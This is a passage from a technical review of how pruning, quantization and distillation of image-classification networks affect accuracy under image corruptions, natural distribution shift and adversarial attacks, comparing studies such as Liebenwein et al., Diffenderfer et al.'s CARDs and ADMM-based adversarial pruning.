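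| Network and dataset | Weights: clean | Weights: corrupted, average | Weights: worst corruption | Filters: clean | Filters: corrupted, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 81.6 | 76.8 | 0.0 | 53.1 | 33.5 |
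| DeeplabV3, Pascal VOC | 58.9 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Corruption lowered the average potential of most networks, often by about 20 points. The largest drop was for DeeplabV3, which labels each pixel rather than the whole image. For all but one of these networks, at least one corruption brought the potential to zero, meaning that no pruned version stayed within half a point of the dense network. ResNet20's potential was at or close to zero under Gaussian, impulse and shot noise, which also did the most damage in Hooker and colleagues' tests.

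A potential of zero can reflect a small loss of accuracy. The margin is 0.5 points, or 50 images in a test set of 10,000, so a network whose accuracy under noise fell by 0.6 points at every sparsity would score zero, as would one whose accuracy collapsed. Liebenwein and colleagues found the same trends with margins from 0 to 5 points, but the potential does not show how large a loss is.

They therefore also measured the difference in excess error, which is the loss from pruning on shifted images minus the loss from pruning on clean ones:

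$$\Delta = \big[\mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}'}(\text{pruned}) - \mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}'}(\text{dense})\big] - \big[\mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{pruned}) - \mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{dense})\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}'$ is the shifted distribution. In the example above, the network at 90% sparsity loses 2.0 points on noisy images and 0.4 on clean ones, so $\Delta$ is 1.6 points. For ResNet20, $\Delta$ averaged over all corruptions grew with sparsity, reaching more than 2 points with weight pruning and more than 3 with filter pruning. The same calculation for the ResNet-50 of Hooker and colleagues gives 0.8 points at 70% sparsity and about 3.2 at 90%. The average harm is therefore quite similar in the two studies, although they used different datasets and severities.

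### Similarity to the dense network and the role of width

Pruned networks keep some of the original network's behavior despite their extra errors. Liebenwein and colleagues added random noise to 1,000 test images and compared predictions. Pruned ResNet20 networks agreed with the dense network they came from more often than a separately trained dense network did, although the agreement fell as sparsity rose.

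They also reduced images to the 10% of pixels that mattered most to one network and tested another network on them. Pixels chosen for the dense network were enough for its pruned versions to classify the images confidently, but not for a separately trained network. A pruned network therefore seems to rely on much the same features as the dense network it came from, but it makes more mistakes when noise disturbs them.

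WRN16-8, the exception in the table, is a wide and fairly shallow network. Its prune potential hardly changed at any level of random noise that Liebenwein and colleagues tested. They suggest that noise may spread out across wide layers and that a shallow network has fewer layers in which to amplify it, but they did not test this, for instance by varying the width alone. The deeper ResNet101 also had little extra average error, so spare capacity could be the explanation instead.

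### Training with some of the corruptions

Liebenwein and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with corrupted images in training. Each time they drew an image, they randomly left it clean or applied one of eight corruptions: impulse noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, contrast, elastic distortion or pixelation. They did the same when retraining after each pruning round. They held out the other seven corruption types and CIFAR-10.1 for testing.

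The table shows the prune potential, in percent, for magnitude pruning of weights. The columns for clean training cover all corruptions, while those for corrupted training cover only the held-out test sets.

| Network | Clean training: average | Clean training: worst | Corrupted training: average | Corrupted training: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 84.7 | 72.6 |
| ResNet56 | 82.3 | 4.6 | 91.3 | 87.8 |
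| VGG16 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| DenseNet22 | 76.0 | 24.9 | 72.7 | 51.8 |
| WRN16-8 | 95.7 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

Training on corrupted images clearly helped weight-pruned networks. The worst case improved for every network, and the link between sparsity and extra error almost disappeared except in small networks such as ResNet20. Liebenwein and colleagues conclude that training with many weights gives a large network some robustness without special measures, and that corrupted training images can replace that robustness in a pruned network.

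Filter pruning benefited much less. With the simplest filter method, the average potential on unseen corruptions rose for ResNet56 and ResNet110 but fell for the other four, for example from 66.3% to 41.5% for VGG16 and from 58.2% to 20.0% for DenseNet22. The potential measures how much one can prune before falling behind the dense network, which should also improve with corrupted training images. A lower potential therefore does not show that these networks became less accurate on corrupted images.

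The held-out corruptions also resembled the training ones. Gaussian noise was new to the networks, but they had trained on impulse and shot noise, and on corruptions from all four groups. Liebenwein and colleagues expect larger losses on shifts of a different kind. They advise against pruning when unexpected shifts may occur, and recommend moderate pruning when a developer knows only some of the shifts in advance.

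### Studies that found no harm

Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They pruned trained CIFAR-10 networks in steps of 10%, up to 70%, fine-tuned them for 40 epochs on clean images, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. They compared three methods:

- **Weight pruning** was global magnitude pruning (VGG-19 and PreResNet-110).
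- **Filter pruning** removed the smallest filters in selected layers (VGG-16 and ResNet-110).
- **Channel pruning** used a penalty during training to push the scaling factors of unneeded channels towards zero, and then removed those channels (VGG-19 and ResNet-164).

With weight and filter pruning, accuracy on corrupted images stayed the same or improved at every severity. Channel pruning did not harm VGG-19, but ResNet-164's accuracy on corrupted images started to fall at about 60% pruning. Mitra and colleagues suggest that the information a network needs to classify corrupted images is spread over many channels, so narrow networks have fewer channels to spare. The stable results for the wide WRN16-8 fit this explanation.

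Mitra and colleagues write in their abstract that pruning "substantially improves" corruption robustness, but in their list of findings they claim only that it has no negative impact. The ResNet-164 result contradicts this weaker claim too. The drop may partly reflect lower clean accuracy, because they measure robustness as plain accuracy averaged over the corruptions.

The filter-pruning result for ResNet-110 is weaker than it looks. The pruning covered only the first layer of each block in the first of the network's three stages. In the standard design, this stage holds about 5% of the network's 1.7 million weights, so removing 70% of the filters in those layers deletes only about 3% of the weights. An almost intact network would be expected to keep its robustness.

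The weight-pruning result is more informative and is compatible with the findings of Liebenwein and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, their VGG16 and ResNet110 could lose on average 81% and 78% of their weights before accuracy on corrupted images dropped by more than half a point. Mitra and colleagues stopped at 70%. They also averaged over all corruption types, so small gains on other corruptions could have hidden a loss under noise. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 of Hooker and colleagues lost only 0.8 points more on corrupted images than on clean ones at 70% sparsity. All three studies fit the view that moderate weight pruning does little average harm, and that larger losses appear at higher sparsity and under noise.

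Mitra and colleagues also cite Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that global weight pruning preserves more corruption robustness than filter pruning does. Liebenwein and colleagues saw the same difference in all their corruption tests.

Calibration is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A network that is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 90% confidence is overconfident by 10 points on those images. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over ten confidence groups, weighted by the number of images in each. Weight-pruned networks had a lower calibration error than their dense versions at every sparsity, and pruning did not make calibration worse on corrupted images. At the highest corruption severity, the calibration error rose by more than 400%, and accuracy fell from over 90% on clean images to below 55%.

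*Task-specific Deep LDA pruning of neural networks* is an earlier positive result. In it, Tian, Arbel and Clark (2019) argued that pruning can remove features that only confuse the network. They gave each neuron $j$ in the last hidden layer the score

$$v_j = \frac{\sigma_b^2(j)}{\sigma_w^2(j)},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the neuron's output between classes and $\sigma_w^2$ is its variance within a class. A neuron with values of 4 and 1 separates the classes well and scores 4, while one with values of 1 and 4 scores 0.25. They then traced the useful neurons back through the earlier layers, removed the filters that contributed little to them, and retrained the network.

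Tian and colleagues' method removed 98% to 99% of the weights of VGG16 with less than a 1% loss of accuracy. On photographs of faces labelled by age, one network about a third of the original size was over 3% more accurate than the original. They report that smaller networks were also less vulnerable to Gaussian, Poisson and speckle noise, and to attacks such as FGSM.

These networks had far more capacity than their tasks required because they were designed for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Pruning probably reduced overfitting, which would raise accuracy on both clean and noisy images. Hooker and colleagues pruned a network on the large task it was designed for, where there is less to gain from pruning. Tian and colleagues limit their claim to the cases they tested.

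The pruning method can matter as well as the amount. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robustness Lottery*, built a visual tool to compare methods on CIFAR-10-C. It uses the fact that a network's last layer scores class $k$ by

$$w_k^\top h = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha_k ,$$

where $h$ is the list of features the network has computed for the image, $w_k$ are the weights for the class and $\alpha_k$ is the angle between them. If a corruption only shortens $h$, the ranking of the classes stays the same (leaving aside any constant offsets). If it turns $h$ towards another class, the prediction can change. Sparse subnetworks selected from random, untrained weights were surprisingly robust to corruption in their tests, and their features had a different geometry from those of ordinary trained networks. Such subnetworks belong to the work on lottery tickets.

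### Photographs from a different source

There is much less evidence on natural distribution shift. Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that its makers selected to be very hard for classifiers. The dense ResNet-50 classified 0.89% of them correctly, compared with 0.62% for networks pruned to 50% sparsity and 0.36% at 90%. The 60% relative drop at 90% sparsity amounts to about 40 photographs. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses, is more informative here and fell from 7.56% to 4.47%. Pruning did hurt, but accuracy on this test starts so close to zero that the results are weak evidence about ordinary new photographs.

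Liebenwein and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.1 and on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in unusual poses and settings. They plotted the prune potential for these sets beside the corruption results but did not analyse them separately. On the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1, their margin is only ten images, so chance could easily change the prune potential. Their experiments with corrupted training images are more informative. CIFAR-10.1 was among the held-out test sets, and VGG16's lowest prune potential on any of these sets was 96.8%. This suggests that heavy weight pruning barely reduced that network's accuracy on the new images.

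*Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest losses under natural shift. The experiments used Office-31, which has about 4,100 pictures of 31 kinds of office object from three sources: Amazon product photographs, low-quality webcam pictures, and high-quality digital SLR pictures. Shen, Edalati and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNets on each source, tested them on the other two, and averaged the results over the six shifts.

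The networks were compressed with filter pruning, 8-bit quantization after training, and distillation into a smaller network. The table compares networks with about 11.2 million weights each. It lists their accuracy, in percent, on held-out images from the training source and on images from the other sources.

| Network | Weights removed | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, uncompressed | 0% | 91.0 | 68.8 |
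| Pruned from ResNet-34 | 47% | 89.7 | 62.7 |
| Pruned from ResNet-50 | 53% | 89.3 | 61.8 |
| Pruned from ResNet-101 | 74% | 90.9 | 51.0 |
| Pruned from ResNet-152 | 81% | 89.0 | 41.8 |
| ResNet-18, distilled from ResNet-34 | – | 93.1 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-18, distilled from ResNet-152 | – | 92.4 | 69.1 |

These networks have similar accuracy on the same source, but their accuracy on other sources ranges from 42% to 70%. Pruning ResNet-152 to this size lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points on the same source and by 36.8 points on the others. The 36.8-point loss is far larger than any average loss in the corruption studies. Pruning only 10% of ResNet-50's weights lowered its accuracy on the other sources by just 0.7 points.

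Shen and colleagues conclude that it is better to prune a small network than a large one to reach a given size. Their results support this advice for the method they used. At 4.5 million weights, a pruned ResNet-18 had 66.2% accuracy on other sources, and a pruned ResNet-152 had 20.1%. But the ResNet-18 had lost 60% of its weights and the ResNet-152 had lost 92%.

The losses may have been so large because pruning destroyed some of the general features that the networks had learned from the huge ImageNet dataset. Retraining then used only the images from one source, fewer than 500 in the case of the SLR camera, which would be enough to restore accuracy on that source but not on the others. Shen and colleagues write that they retrained the pruned networks "from scratch". If that means they also discarded the remaining weights, the pruned networks lost all their ImageNet training, while the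 distilled networks started from it. The comparison would then be weak evidence about the effect of pruning itself.

The average accuracy drop for ResNet-101 is also unreliable. On the shift from SLR pictures to Amazon photographs, the uncompressed network had 24.4% accuracy, while the version with 45% of its weights removed had 55.8%. The other four uncompressed networks had between 47% and 64%, so the ResNet-101 baseline probably failed in training. With this result included, pruning seems to lower ResNet-101's accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. On the other five shifts, the average drop was 6.7 points.

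Quantization reduced accuracy much less than pruning did. Shen and colleagues quantized the networks they had fine-tuned on Amazon photographs, which cut memory use to about a quarter. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average on the webcam and SLR pictures and by 1.5 points on Amazon photographs, so quantization caused no extra loss under the shift. Pruning ResNet-50 to about half its size lowered accuracy by roughly 13 points on the same two shifts. They did not test 4-bit or 2-bit networks.

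Their attack results for the same quantized networks need more caution. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the full-precision ResNet-18 to zero accuracy at the larger of two strengths, while the 8-bit version kept exactly 87.9% at both strengths of this attack and of another gradient-based attack. Shen and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, and they note that their quantization software could not compute gradients, so these attacks probably failed. At the strongest setting of salt-and-pepper noise, which needs no gradients, the 8-bit ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were more accurate than their full-precision versions, and the other three networks were less accurate.

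These natural-shift results cover only convolutional networks, with no vision transformers or CLIP models. The only detailed figures come from one small dataset and from photographs on which even the dense network fails. None of the studies reports results on the new ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues, or on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. According to Shen and colleagues, Iofinova and colleagues studied how well pruned ImageNet networks adapt to new tasks, but those networks had further training on the new classes. The results therefore measure how well a pruned network learns, not how well it classifies unfamiliar photographs of the classes it already knows.

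## Lottery-ticket compression that keeps accuracy on corrupted images

Hooker and colleagues pruned their ResNet-50 gradually during a single training run, and it lost three to four times as many accuracy points on noisy images as on clean ones. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) attribute such losses to the pruning method rather than to sparsity itself. They compared six methods and found that the four related to lottery tickets could produce networks about as accurate as the dense original on both clean and corrupted images. They call these networks CARDs (compact, accurate and robust deep networks).

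### The pruning methods

The two traditional methods are one-shot pruning followed by fine-tuning and the gradual pruning that Hooker and colleagues used. Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding prune in many rounds, each removing about 20% of the remaining weights.

Edge-popup and biprop never train the weights. They search for a good subnetwork inside a network of random weights. Edge-popup gives each connection a score $s$ in addition to its fixed random weight $w$. Neuron $v$ then receives the input

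$$I_v = \sum_u w_{uv}\, Z_u\, h(s_{uv}),$$

where $Z_u$ is the output of neuron $u$ in the previous layer, and $h$ is 1 for the connections with the highest scores and 0 for the rest. Training changes only the scores. Because $h$ is a step function, edge-popup uses the straight-through estimator and updates each score by

$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, w_{uv} Z_u ,$$

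where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If a larger input to $v$ would lower the loss, every connection that would raise this input gains score. A deleted connection can therefore come back and displace an active one. Biprop searches in a similar way but also binarizes the remaining weights.

### Accuracy at 95% sparsity

The main tests used a ResNet-18 with about 11.2 million weights at 80%, 90% and 95% sparsity. Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it on clean images, on images with added Gaussian noise, and with AugMix, which blends each image with randomly altered copies of itself. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C, averaged over three runs. The edge-popup and biprop networks in the table used global pruning.

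| Network | Clean training | AugMix | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95.1 / 73.7 | 95.5 / 89.2 | 93.9 / 85.6 |
| Learning-rate rewinding, 95% | 95.7 / 75.6 | 96.1 / 89.6 | 93.9 / 86.3 |
| Weight rewinding, 95% | 95.1 / 74.3 | 95.8 / 89.7 | 93.8 / 86.0 |
| Edge-popup, 95% | 94.0 / 73.1 | 94.5 / 87.8 | 92.6 / 84.3 |
| Biprop, 95% | 93.8 / 73.8 | 94.2 / 87.5 | 92.5 / 84.4 |

Both rewound networks beat the dense one on corrupted images under all three kinds of training. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning did not produce CARDs. However, Mitra and colleagues found that fine-tuning can work at lower sparsity, up to 70%.

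Augmentation matters far more than pruning for accuracy on corrupted images. AugMix raised the dense network's accuracy by 15.5 points, while learning-rate rewinding raised it by 1.9 points after clean training and by 0.4 with AugMix. Diffenderfer and colleagues report 89.6% for one AugMix setup but 90.1% for the same setup in their breakdown by corruption type, so the 0.4-point gain is no larger than the variation between their own measurements.

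The comparison favours the rewound networks in two ways. The rewound networks are plain ResNet-18s, while the dense baseline is a pre-activation ResNet-18, which orders the operations in each block differently. Learning-rate rewinding also keeps the trained weights between rounds, so about 13 rounds of pruning give the remaining weights far more training than usual. Weight rewinding discards most of this extra training, and its gain after clean training was only 0.6 points. Retraining a dense network for as many rounds would show how much of the gain comes from pruning.

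The edge-popup and biprop networks are slightly less accurate than the dense one but much smaller. Each remaining weight takes one bit, so at 95% sparsity the weights take 0.56 megabits, compared with 358 for the dense network. Storing the positions of those weights takes at least another 3.2 megabits if the zeros are spread evenly, which makes the network about 95 times smaller than the dense one, not 640 times. Accuracy also depends on how the sparsity is spread across layers. With AugMix, uniform pruning lowered the accuracy of edge-popup on corrupted images from 87.8% to 85.7%.

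### Sensitivity to single frequencies

An image is a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves carry gradual changes in brightness, and fast waves carry fine detail and most kinds of noise. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this to map which frequencies disturb a network. The method adds a single wave pattern to every test image:

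$$\tilde{x} = x + r\,\epsilon\, U_{ij},$$

where $U_{ij}$ is the pattern with frequency $(i,j)$, scaled to a Euclidean length of 1, $r$ is a random sign for each colour channel, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. Measuring the error rate for every frequency gives a heatmap with low frequencies at the centre and high ones at the edges.

Diffenderfer and colleagues used strengths of 3, 4 and 6. On a 32-by-32 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a strength of 4 produces a root-mean-square change of about 0.125. This is four times the usual adversarial budget of 8/255, but the pattern does not target the network's weak points.

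They used the heatmaps to find out why rewinding works better than fine-tuning. At 95% sparsity, they compared pruning in 1, 4, 8, 13 and 18 rounds. Four rounds must each remove about 53% of the remaining weights to reach this sparsity, while 13 rounds remove about 21% each. More rounds made the networks less sensitive, especially near the centre of the map. Neither extending fine-tuning from 40 to 148 epochs nor rewinding after a single pruning step matched this. Their results suggest, however, that fewer rounds than usual might be enough. Learning-rate rewinding also made the networks less sensitive to the patterns than weight rewinding did, most visibly at a strength of 6.

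The methods differ in a related way on CIFAR-10-C. The table covers ResNet-18 networks trained on clean images, at about 90% sparsity. The last four columns are averages over the corruption types in each group, in percent.

| Network | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 73.7 | 53.2 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 79.4 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 76.6 | 54.4 | 77.4 | 87.7 | 82.2 |
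| Weight rewinding | 74.5 | 52.4 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 80.6 |
| Edge-popup | 75.6 | 60.5 | 73.9 | 85.0 | 80.6 |
| Biprop | 75.1 | 61.9 | 73.0 | 84.8 | 79.1 |

Learning-rate rewinding gained most under blur and only about a point under noise. Edge-popup and biprop gained seven to nine points under noise but lost slightly under weather effects. Networks with similar average robustness can therefore resist quite different corruptions.

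### Choosing networks by the frequencies in the test images

Augmentation also protects against some corruptions more than others. Yin and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise improves robustness to high-frequency corruptions but reduces it for low-frequency ones. Diffenderfer and colleagues' rewound ResNet-18 networks had the same trade-off at 80% sparsity. On noisy images, the network trained on Gaussian noise had 91.7% accuracy and the network trained with AugMix had 78.5%. On images with altered contrast, their accuracies were 68.8% and 92.1%, respectively.

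Diffenderfer and colleagues therefore combined networks trained in the two ways into an ensemble called the CARD-Deck. The simpler version uses every network for every image. The domain-adaptive version compares the frequency content of the test images with that of each augmented training set and uses only the networks trained on the most similar data.

The gate helps small decks most. For a deck of two ResNet-18 networks pruned to 80% sparsity with learning-rate rewinding, it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 89.7% to 90.9%. Always picking the better network for each corruption type would give about 91.5%. With six networks, the gate raised accuracy only from 91.9% to 92.0%. The gate made more mistakes on frost and JPEG compression. It also ignores sparsity, although the better augmentation for impulse noise depends on the sparsity level.

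The best decks used WideResNet-18, a wider network. The table compares gated decks of six networks at 95% sparsity with a single dense network trained with AugMix. Accuracy is in percent on the clean and corrupted test sets, and memory is in megabits.

| Network or deck | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-100-C | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dense network | 95.6 / 89.3 | 77.5 / 66.1 | about 1,430 |
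| Learning-rate rewinding | 96.8 / 92.75 | 80.6 / 71.3 | 429 |
| Weight rewinding | 96.7 / 92.2 | 80.4 / 71.0 | 429 |
| Edge-popup | 95.3 / 90.6 | 79.1 / 69.7 | 13 |
| Biprop | 95.2 / 90.5 | 77.8 / 68.7 | 13 |

The best deck set a new record on both corrupted datasets. The results show that six pruned networks can be more accurate than one dense network while using less than a third of its memory. Because combining several networks usually raises accuracy even without pruning, and the dense reference is a single network, the results do not show that pruned networks make a better ensemble than dense ones.

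### Theoretical support

Diffenderfer and colleagues base their argument that CARDs exist on earlier theorems about random networks. If a random network is sufficiently large compared with a target network $f$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it contains a subnetwork $F$ such that

$$\sup_{x} \|f(x) - F(x)\| \le \epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. Versions of the theorem cover full-precision and binary weights. If $f$ is accurate and robust, $F$ should be too, because it gives almost the same scores on every input, including corrupted images. For a weighted average of $n$ networks, the triangle inequality gives the same tolerance with probability at least $(1-\delta)^n$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and six networks, this is about 94%.

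The argument assumes that an accurate and robust dense network exists and that the random network is large enough to contain a copy of it. It does not show that edge-popup or biprop will find the copy. It also does not explain why rewinding works, since rewinding trains the weights.

A separate bound supports the gate. Let $f^a$ be a network trained with augmentation $a$, $\hat S_a$ its augmented training set, $D_a$ the distribution behind that set, and $D_c$ the distribution of images with corruption $c$. Writing $R$ for accuracy,

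$$R(D_c, f^a) \ge R(\hat S_a, f^a) - \big|R(D_a, f^a) - R(\hat S_a, f^a)\big| - \big|R(D_c, f^a) - R(D_a, f^a)\big| .$$

Suppose a network has 99% accuracy on its augmented training images and loses 5 points on new images with the same augmentation. If corruption lowers accuracy by another 6 points, the network's accuracy is at least 88%, and if it lowers accuracy by another 20 points, at least 74%. Diffenderfer and colleagues relate the drop from corruption to a distance between $D_a$ and $D_c$, which a good gate would keep small. The inequality does not depend on sparsity, so it supports a gated ensemble of dense networks equally well.

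### Follow-up studies and larger datasets

*Models Out of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the CARD study, tested the same pruning families on CIFAR-10 with three architectures (Conv8, ResNet-18 and VGG16) at 50% to 95% sparsity. It looked for effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on shifted images than a network's clean accuracy predicts.

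For low-frequency shifts, clean accuracy usually predicted robustness well, whatever the pruning method. Frequency analysis places the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 in this group. Clean accuracy was a poor predictor for pixelation, Gaussian noise and impulse noise. Edge-popup and biprop made networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions, and networks with lower clean accuracy were sometimes more robust to these corruptions.

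Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also looked for a property of the networks that would explain these results. The Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly small input changes alter the output, was rarely a good predictor, though among networks pruned with rewinding, those with a lower norm did better on mid-frequency corruptions. No measure explained the results consistently. Li and colleagues also say it is unclear why some pruning methods help and others hurt.

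Spare capacity probably matters too, not only the pruning method. Liebenwein and colleagues used a procedure much like learning-rate rewinding, yet their ResNet20 had a prune potential at or near zero under noise. That network has about 0.27 million weights, a fortieth as many as the ResNet-18 used by Diffenderfer and colleagues.

All the ticket results above come from 32-by-32-pixel images. The closest ImageNet test is in *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which studied dynamic sparse training, where the connections change during training, as in Flying Bird. On CIFAR-100-C, a ResNet-34 trained this way at 50% sparsity beat its dense version on 18 of 19 corruption types. Wu and colleagues suggest that the changing connections act as a regularizer and make the network rely more on low-frequency features. They also cite Timpl and colleagues, who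 found that networks with a fixed sparse structure can become more robust when extra width and depth make up for the missing weights.

On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks at only 10% sparsity. The dense version averaged 38.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C. The sparse networks gained mainly on noise, and one of them was nearly 25% more accurate than the dense network under the most severe Gaussian and impulse noise. This is a relative gain, which would raise 10% accuracy to about 12.5%. A network at 10% sparsity is hardly smaller than a dense one, so the result does not show that a heavily pruned ImageNet classifier can keep its accuracy on corrupted images.

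## Pruning methods designed to preserve adversarial robustness

Magnitude pruning selects weights without regard to adversarial attacks, even when adversarial training precedes and follows it. Researchers have therefore designed methods that choose which weights to remove partly by their effect on robustness to attack. Piras and colleagues call this approach adversarial pruning and found 26 such methods among more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness.

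### The objective

Ordinary pruning looks for the mask with the lowest loss on the training images. Adversarial pruning replaces that loss with the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget $\epsilon$. In the notation of the first section, the ideal mask is

$$m^* \in \underset{\|m\|_0 \le k}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i),$$

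where $k$ is the number of weights to keep and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of image $x_i$.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real network. Trying every mask is infeasible, as in ordinary pruning, and each mask now also requires its own search for the worst perturbations, which PGD only approximates. Gradient descent cannot adjust the mask in small steps either, because every entry is 0 or 1.

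The formula also holds the weights $\theta$ fixed, but nearly every method fine-tunes the remaining weights after pruning, so the best mask before fine-tuning may not be the best one afterwards. The methods below therefore replace the problem with an easier one. Some push the weights towards sparsity during adversarial training, and others give each weight an adjustable score.

### Constrained training with ADMM

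Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, drop the mask and constrain the weights. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights of layer $i$, and let $S_i$ be the set of all versions of that layer that are sparse enough. Their problem is

$$\min_{\theta,\, z}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_i = z_i, \;\; z_i \in S_i .$$

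The copy $z$ is always sparse, while $\theta$ is free to change during training. An optimization method called ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers) gradually brings the two together. It uses a third list of numbers, $u$, which records how far apart they have stayed. Each round has three steps:

1. Train $\theta$ on PGD examples, with the extra penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta_i - z_i + u_i\|^2$ for each layer. The constant $\rho$ sets its strength.
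2. Set $z_i$ to $\theta_i + u_i$, but replace all except the largest entries with zero.
3. Add the remaining difference $\theta_i - z_i$ to $u_i$.

Suppose a layer has the weights 0.9 and 0.3 and can keep only one. Then $z$ is (0.9, 0), and the penalty pulls the second weight towards zero with strength $0.3\rho$. If training lowers this weight only to 0.2, because lowering it further would raise the adversarial loss by more than it reduces the penalty, $u$ becomes 0.2 for that weight. The next pull has strength $0.4\rho$, and the pull keeps growing as long as the weight is not zero.

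According to Piras and colleagues, the full procedure starts from an adversarially trained dense network. After the ADMM rounds, it removes the smallest-magnitude weights and fine-tunes the rest adversarially. Most of the removed weights should already be close to zero, so removing them does little damage.

The same procedure can prune individual weights or whole filters, depending on how one defines $S_i$. Ye and colleagues also tried column pruning, which removes the weights at the same position in every filter of a layer. On CIFAR-10, pruning individual weights preserved the most clean and robust accuracy, followed by column pruning and then filter pruning.

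To see how much ADMM contributes, they also pruned adversarially trained ResNets in one step and retrained them. For a network cut to half its width, robust accuracy was 37.9% with ADMM and 38.1% without it. For a network cut to a sixteenth of its width, robust accuracy was 38.0% with ADMM and 36.2% without it. Without retraining, almost every network pruned in one step fell to 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing.

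### A pruned large network or a small one from scratch

A developer who needs a small robust network could adversarially train one from scratch instead of pruning a large one. Liu and colleagues had found that, with ordinary training, training a small network from scratch is no worse than pruning filters from a large one. Ye and colleagues tested whether this also holds with adversarial training. They used filter pruning, so the pruned network has the same shape as the small one.

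The table shows their results for ResNets on CIFAR-10. Width 16 is a standard ResNet-18, and width 1 has a sixteenth as many filters in each layer. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255, in percent.

| Final width | Trained from scratch | Pruned from twice the width | Pruned from width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2 / 34.4 | 64.5 / 37.9 | 64.2 / 38.0 |
| 2 | 71.2 / 42.5 | 73.2 / 43.1 | 71.8 / 42.9 |
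| 4 | 77.4 / 45.0 | 78.1 / 45.5 | 78.9 / 47.2 |
| 8 | 77.3 / 47.3 | 81.8 / 48.0 | 81.8 / 48.0 |

Pruning gave higher robust accuracy in every comparison. The gain was 3.5 points at the smallest width but mostly less than one point at the others, which is within sampling error for 10,000 test images. Starting from a much larger network than necessary did not reliably help. Ye and colleagues also chose each network's checkpoint by its loss on the test images, which inflates all the figures, and they attacked the CIFAR-10 networks only with PGD.

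The difference was far larger on handwritten digits. Adversarial training failed on the two smallest networks, which reached 11.35% accuracy, the same as answering "1" for every image. Pruning a network from width 8 to width 1 gave 97.3% clean and 92.2% robust accuracy.

This result changes how one should read the capacity argument of Mądry and colleagues, who had seen small networks fail in the same way. The pruned network has the same shape as the one that failed, so a network of that size can represent a robust digit classifier, and the failure was in training. Ye and colleagues tried seven weight initializations, three optimizers and ten random seeds. Almost every combination got stuck at 11.35% robust accuracy, and the best averaged 70.5%. They suggest that a larger network gives the optimizer more routes to a good solution, and that pruning can then remove the extra weights.

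They also gave small networks the starting weights of larger ones to test the lottery ticket hypothesis. Most of the smallest networks still failed, although one of width 2 with starting weights from a network of width 8 reached 90.2% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues later found sparse tickets that came close to the dense network after adversarial training, so these failures do not rule out robust tickets.

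### Joining pruning, factorization and quantization

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, use ADMM to combine three kinds of compression in one method, Adversarially Trained Model Compression (ATMC). They write each layer's weight matrix as

$$W = UV + C, \qquad \|U\|_0 + \|V\|_0 + \|C\|_0 \le k,$$

where the limit $k$ on nonzero entries applies to all layers together. The product $UV$ captures regularities in the matrix, and $C$ corrects individual entries. For example, take a 4-by-4 matrix that contains only ones, except for a single 5. Stored directly, it has 16 nonzero numbers. One column of ones in $U$, one row of ones in $V$ and a single 4 in $C$ describe it with nine.

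A second constraint, for quantization, limits the nonzero entries of each matrix to $2^b$ different values. The method learns these values during training, and they need not be evenly spaced.

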